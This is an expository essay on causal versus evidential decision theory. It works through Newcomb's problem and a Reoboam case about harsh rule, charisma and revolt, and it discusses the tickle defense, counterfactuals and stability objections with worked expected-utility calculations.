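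The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld divided the states of Newcomb's problem differently, by whether the prediction is correct:

| Act | Predicted correctly | Predicted incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about both kinds of choice, whether the prediction is correct is probabilistically independent of the act. Counting value in dollars, V is 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. But whether the prediction is correct is not causally independent of the act. Once the million is in the box, the agent makes the prediction correct by taking one box and incorrect by taking both. Likewise, revolt is equally probable given either of Reoboam's acts, yet his act helps determine whether it happens.

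To calculate U from this table, the agent needs the probability that the prediction would be correct if he took one box, and the probability that it would be correct if he took both. Let m be his probability that the million is there. The first is then m and the second is 1 − m, so that

U(one box) = 1,000,000m

U(both boxes) = 1,000(1 − m) + 1,001,000m = 1,000,000m + 1,000

and taking both boxes is better by 1,000, as it was when the states were the contents of the box.

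Seidenfeld's table differs from Reoboam's first table in that neither act dominates. Taking one box is better if the prediction is correct, and taking both is better if it is incorrect, so someone who favors one box must rely on the probabilities. With Reoboam's table, the evidential decision theorist also has a dominance argument.

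## Objections to the causal verdict and the replies

An evidential decision theorist can defend harshness without a dominance argument by pointing to how past kings fared. Harsh kings lost their thrones no more often than kind ones and also had the extra taxes and labor, so their reigns were worth 60 on average, compared with 50 for kind kings. Philosophers developed this objection and the other main ones for Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles, but the applications to Reoboam and the numbers in them are not theirs.

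### The success of harsh kings

In Newcomb's problem, this objection is called "Why ain'cha rich?" If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. Causal decision theorists often answer that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people. A kind king can't give this answer, because nobody in his case set out to reward harshness.

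Seidenfeld put the objection in terms of prices by asking what one would pay for the proceeds of a friend's choice. Suppose a merchant can buy whatever Reoboam's reign turns out to be worth. He should pay up to 60 if he hears that Reoboam has chosen harshness, but only up to 50 if he hears that Reoboam has chosen kindness. Reoboam has the same information about kings as the merchant, so it seems odd for him to choose the reign that a well-informed buyer values less.

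The causal reply is that harsh kings were luckier in their character, and that each of them would have done better by being kind. The merchant pays more for a harsh reign because it probably belongs to a charismatic king. Now suppose he has already bought the proceeds from a king who is about to be harsh, and has a chance to talk him out of it. The king's charisma would stay as it is, with a probability of 0.8, and the proceeds would rise from 60 to

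0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80

so the merchant should pay up to 20 to change the king's mind. If he had bought from a king who was about to be kind, he should pay up to 20 to stop him from turning harsh, which would lower the proceeds from 50 to 30. The merchant prefers to buy harsh reigns, but he wants every king whose reign he owns to rule kindly. Reoboam is like a merchant who has already bought, since he can't exchange his reign for another king's.

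The success argument also looks different if one compares theories instead of acts. In Newcomb's problem, people can become richer by resolving early enough to take one box, but adopting a theory does not give a king charisma. If half of all kings have charisma, a dynasty that always followed V based on the old record would average 45 per reign, and one that always followed U would average 65.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, offer a newer argument from success. They describe a single choice in which an agent who follows causal decision theory loses money in expectation, and they extend it to a Dutch book, a series of bets that guarantees a loss. If they are right, causal decision theory needs changing somewhere. But their argument gives no reason to change the theory's advice to Reoboam, because he does better by 20 if he follows that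 advice, whichever type of king he is.

### What Reoboam knows about himself

In a dynasty where every king was harsh, harshness would no longer be a sign of charisma, and a king who knew this would get no reassurance from being harsh. Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that a single agent can often reach the same position just through self-knowledge. Decision theorists call this the "tickle defense" of evidential decision theory. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains the name with a man who feels a tickle in his little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. Once he notices the tickle, he learns nothing more about the box from his choice. Few agents have such a tickle, but Eells thought they could know their own beliefs and desires, which would serve the same purpose.

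Let C be a trait that influences an act A, and let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells held that C can influence A only through T, so that

P(A|T and C) = P(A|T and not-C).

Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so A is no evidence about C for an agent who already knows T. In Khan's version of the smoking case, the gene that causes cancer also causes a liking for cigarettes. A smoker who knows how much he likes cigarettes learns nothing more about his genes by lighting one, so the evidential theory permits him to smoke.

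For Reoboam, T might be a leaning toward harshness or toward kindness. Suppose that once he has noticed it, his probability of having charisma is p whichever way he goes on to rule. Then

V(harsh) = 70p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 50p

V(kind) = 90p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 50p

and kindness is better by 20, whatever p is. The same assumption gives Solomon 50 + 50p for sending and 40 + 50p for abstaining. V now agrees with U about both kings.

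Self-knowledge does opposite things to the two kings' evidence about revolt. It removes a misleading correlation for Solomon, whereas for Reoboam it uncovers an influence that the overall record hides. Suppose that half of all kings lean toward harshness and half toward kindness, and that nine in ten follow their leaning. Suppose also that charisma has a probability of 0.875 among those who lean toward harshness and 0.125 among the rest, and that a king's act is no further evidence of it. The 1,000 past reigns would then divide as follows, with revolts rounded to whole numbers:

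| Leaning | Rule | Reigns | Revolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward harshness | Harsh | 450 | 208 |
| Toward harshness | Kind | 50 | 8 |
| Toward kindness | Harsh | 50 | 42 |
| Toward kindness | Kind | 450 | 242 |

There were still 250 revolts against harsh kings and 250 against kind kings. But among kings with the same leaning, harshness raised the revolt rate by 0.3. Reoboam can't find out whether he is charismatic, but he can find out which way he leans, and in either case the table gives him a reason not to be harsh.

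The tickle defense therefore challenges the use of Reoboam's case against evidential decision theory, not the verdict in favor of kindness. Its force depends on how well Reoboam knows himself, though his self-knowledge need not be perfect. V favors harshness only if the probability of charisma is more than 0.4 higher given harshness than given kindness. The difference starts at 0.6, so noticing his leaning has to remove only a third of it. In Solomon's case, the difference would have to fall further, to 0.2.

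Reoboam could still lack the knowledge he needs. According to *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), one of the key ideas of Eells's defense is that a rational agent knows that his choices depend only on his beliefs, his desires and his rational deliberation. This assumption fits the case if charismatic kings are harsh because they feel confident that their subjects will put up with it, and Reoboam can then ask himself how confident he feels. It fails if charisma directly affects how a king speaks, so that he resolves to answer the assembly gently but answers harshly. One might reply that such an answer is hardly a choice.

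A forum post, *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?*, argues that Solomon's wish to send for the woman already gives him the evidence that sending for her would. A commenter on the post describes a harder case, in which kings of both types feel the temptation and the worry, but charismatic kings eventually find a reason to abstain and uncharismatic kings eventually find a reason to go ahead. In Reoboam's version, both types of king would listen to the older and the younger advisers with the same mixed feelings, and differ only in which advice finally persuades them. Reoboam would then have no leaning to notice until he had made up his mind, and being persuaded by the younger advisers would itself be the evidence of charisma.

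Another commenter answers that an ideally rational agent can't have a trait that changes his conclusions in this way. Eells argued similarly. According to Khan, Eells assumed that the agent expects the causes of his own rationality, such as training and genes, to overwhelm any influence of the trait on how he decides. That may hold for ideal agents, but Reoboam could reasonably doubt that he is one. If he does, being harsh may still maximize V, even though his doubt makes harshness no less dangerous.

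Simon Huttegger has tried to explain how an agent could acquire the self-knowledge while deliberating. In his model, which Khan examines, the agent becomes steadily more inclined toward whichever act currently has the higher expected utility, while the evidential link between act and state fades. As a result, an evidential decision theorist in the model takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Treating revolt as the state would not help Reoboam, because revolt already has a probability of 0.5 given either act, so there is no link left to weaken. The link between harshness and charisma has to weaken. He would at first drift toward harshness, then turn back once the difference in the probability of charisma given the two acts fell below 0.4. He would end up choosing kindness unless he had become certain that he would be harsh before then.

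### Whether counterfactuals measure causal influence

Even if U is the right idea, Gibbard and Harper's formula may be the wrong way to calculate it. In the year their paper appeared, critics disputed the truth values and probabilities that Gibbard and Harper gave to counterfactuals. Dorst claims that the formula favors taking one box. In defense of this claim, he argues that agents can hardly trust the predictor to be right about them while believing that it is often wrong in nearby possible worlds. He concludes that one must either reject the formula or accept that taking one box is sometimes rational, and he leans toward the second option.

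Part of this objection does not apply to Reoboam's case, because revolt comes after his choice and depends on it causally. But his charisma was settled beforehand, like the prediction in Newcomb's problem. If the counterfactuals reflected the whole correlation between harshness and charisma, U would be 60 for harshness and 50 for kindness, the same as V.

There is less reason to expect this of charisma than of the prediction. One in five charismatic kings ruled kindly, so a world in which Reoboam keeps his charisma and rules kindly need not be at all remote. A partial carryover would also leave the verdict alone. If a fraction b of the correlation carried over, the probability of charisma would be 0.5 + 0.3b on the supposition that he was harsh and 0.5 − 0.3b on the supposition that he was kind. Then

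U(harsh) = 45 + 15b

U(kind) = 65 − 15b

and kindness would stay ahead unless b were more than two-thirds.

*Two-boxing is irrational* defends the evidential reading of counterfactuals from the standpoint of someone who has not yet decided. Such a person thinks he will very probably get only $1,000 if he takes both boxes, so he has good reason to say that he would get only $1,000 if he were to take both. By the same standard, an undecided Reoboam would have to say that a revolt would be just as likely if he were kind as if he were harsh. But the case stipulates that he believes harsh rule provokes revolt, whatever sort of king practices it, and he can't consistently hold both opinions.

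Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, would add to causal decision theory the rule that an agent should hold fixed everything his decision does not causally affect. That includes Reoboam's charisma, so the rule favors kindness. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, considers agents who know in advance what their choices will lead to, and argues that some supposed problems for causal decision theory are really problems for our theories of supposition. Dorst's objection seems to be of this kind, at least as it applies to Reoboam. It casts doubt on one way of working out what would happen, but it remains clear that harshness is dangerous.

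Lewis objected instead to the assumption that either A □→ S or A □→ not-S is always true. If a coin is never tossed, there may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads. Likewise, if a charismatic king is lenient but would have had a 0.4 chance of facing a revolt had he been harsh, there may be no fact about whether he would have faced one.

Fusco reports in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that Lewis thought the objection decisive but easy to meet. Lewis's version replaces "if I did A, S would happen" with "if I did A, the chance of S would be x", and then averages over the possible values of x. Reoboam assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that harshness would give revolt a chance of 0.4, and 0.5 to the claim that the chance would be 0.9. These are the figures he averaged before, and the same holds for kindness, so U does not change.

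### What Reoboam learns by acting

Someone who learns that he owns a Rolex has evidence that he is rich, but buying one would make him poorer. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* uses this example to distinguish learning that one has done something from bringing it about. V measures the expected value of learning that one has done it, while U measures the expected value of bringing it about. But when an agent acts, he normally also learns that he has acted, which gives the evidential decision theorist another way to object.

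Andy Egan argued in 2007 that agents should sometimes use the causal beliefs they expect to have after acting. In his example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator. A brain lesion makes people murderous and also ruins their aim. She thinks she is unlikely to shoot, and therefore unlikely to have the lesion, so she is fairly confident that she would hit him if she fired. But if she learned that she was going to fire, she would conclude that she probably had the lesion and would miss. Egan thinks she should not shoot, and that causal decision theory goes wrong by relying on her initial confidence.

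Reoboam's opinions change too when he learns what he will do. If he learns that he is harsh, his probability that a revolt would come if he were harsh falls from 0.65 to 0.5, because he then thinks he probably has charisma. If he learns instead that he is kind, his probability that a revolt would come if he were kind rises from 0.35 to 0.5. Scoring each act by the opinion he would have after doing it gives 60 for harshness and 50 for kindness.

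These are the values of V, as the short result in section 3 of Gibbard and Harper's paper guarantees. In the paper on the collapse lemma, Fusco proves the same result for Lewis's version with chances, so Lewis's repair makes no difference here. This is awkward for Egan, who accepts that causal decision theory is right about Newcomb's problem, because his proposal is evidential decision theory in another form and would recommend taking one box.

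Egan's argument assumes that someone who learns A should adopt the probabilities conditional on A. Fusco favors the reply that counterfactuals about chances may require a different updating rule, on which an agent who does A should then expect S to the degree that he previously thought A would bring it about. That rule works badly for Reoboam, who would have to give revolt a probability of 0.65 after choosing harshness, although only half of past harsh kings faced one. He has no good reason to ignore the evidence his act gives about his character.

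A simpler reply lets him learn from his act, but insists that he use what he learns to evaluate both options.

| What Reoboam believes about his choice | Probability of charisma | U(harsh) | U(kind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is undecided | 0.5 | 45 | 65 |
| He is sure he will be harsh | 0.8 | 60 | 80 |
| He is sure he will be kind | 0.2 | 30 | 50 |

Kindness is worth 20 more than harshness in every row. The evidential comparison is between the 60 for harshness in the second row and the 50 for kindness in the third, so it counts in harshness's favor that being harsh would be evidence of the king's charisma. A king who is sure that he will be kind has some reason to be gloomy, since he probably lacks charisma. But he has no reason to switch to harshness, because he could then expect only 30.

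Jeffrey himself later amended evidential decision theory along these lines. As Khan explains, he proposed that an agent should judge his options by the probabilities and values he expects to have at the end of deliberation. If acting on his decision gives Reoboam no evidence about his charisma beyond what the decision itself gave, only a decision to be kind passes this test. After deciding to be harsh, he would value kindness at 80 and harshness at 60.

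In other cases, the causal theory's advice changes with what the agent expects to do. In Death in Damascus, also from Gibbard and Harper's paper, Death has written down in advance where he will look for his victim, based on a very reliable prediction of where the victim will be. In Khan's version, a woman can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1. If Death is right 99 percent of the time, whichever option she is sure she will take has the lower U. When she is sure that she will stay, U is 0.1 for staying and 8.9 for fleeing. When she is sure that she will flee, U is 9.9 for staying and −0.9 for fleeing.

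In Death in Damascus, the agent's choice changes where she thinks Death is, and therefore which city she thinks is safer. In Egan's Murder Lesion case, Mary's choice likewise changes whether she thinks shooting would succeed. Reoboam's choice changes how safe he thinks he is, but not which policy he thinks is safer, because harshness adds the same danger whichever type of king he is.

Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible theory can avoid unstable advice in general while keeping Savage's sure-thing principle. Anyone who wants stability must therefore give up the principle, which supports kindness when the states are whether or not Reoboam has charisma. But the causal advice to Reoboam is already stable, so wanting stable advice for Mary or the woman in Damascus gives a theorist no reason to tell him to be harsh.
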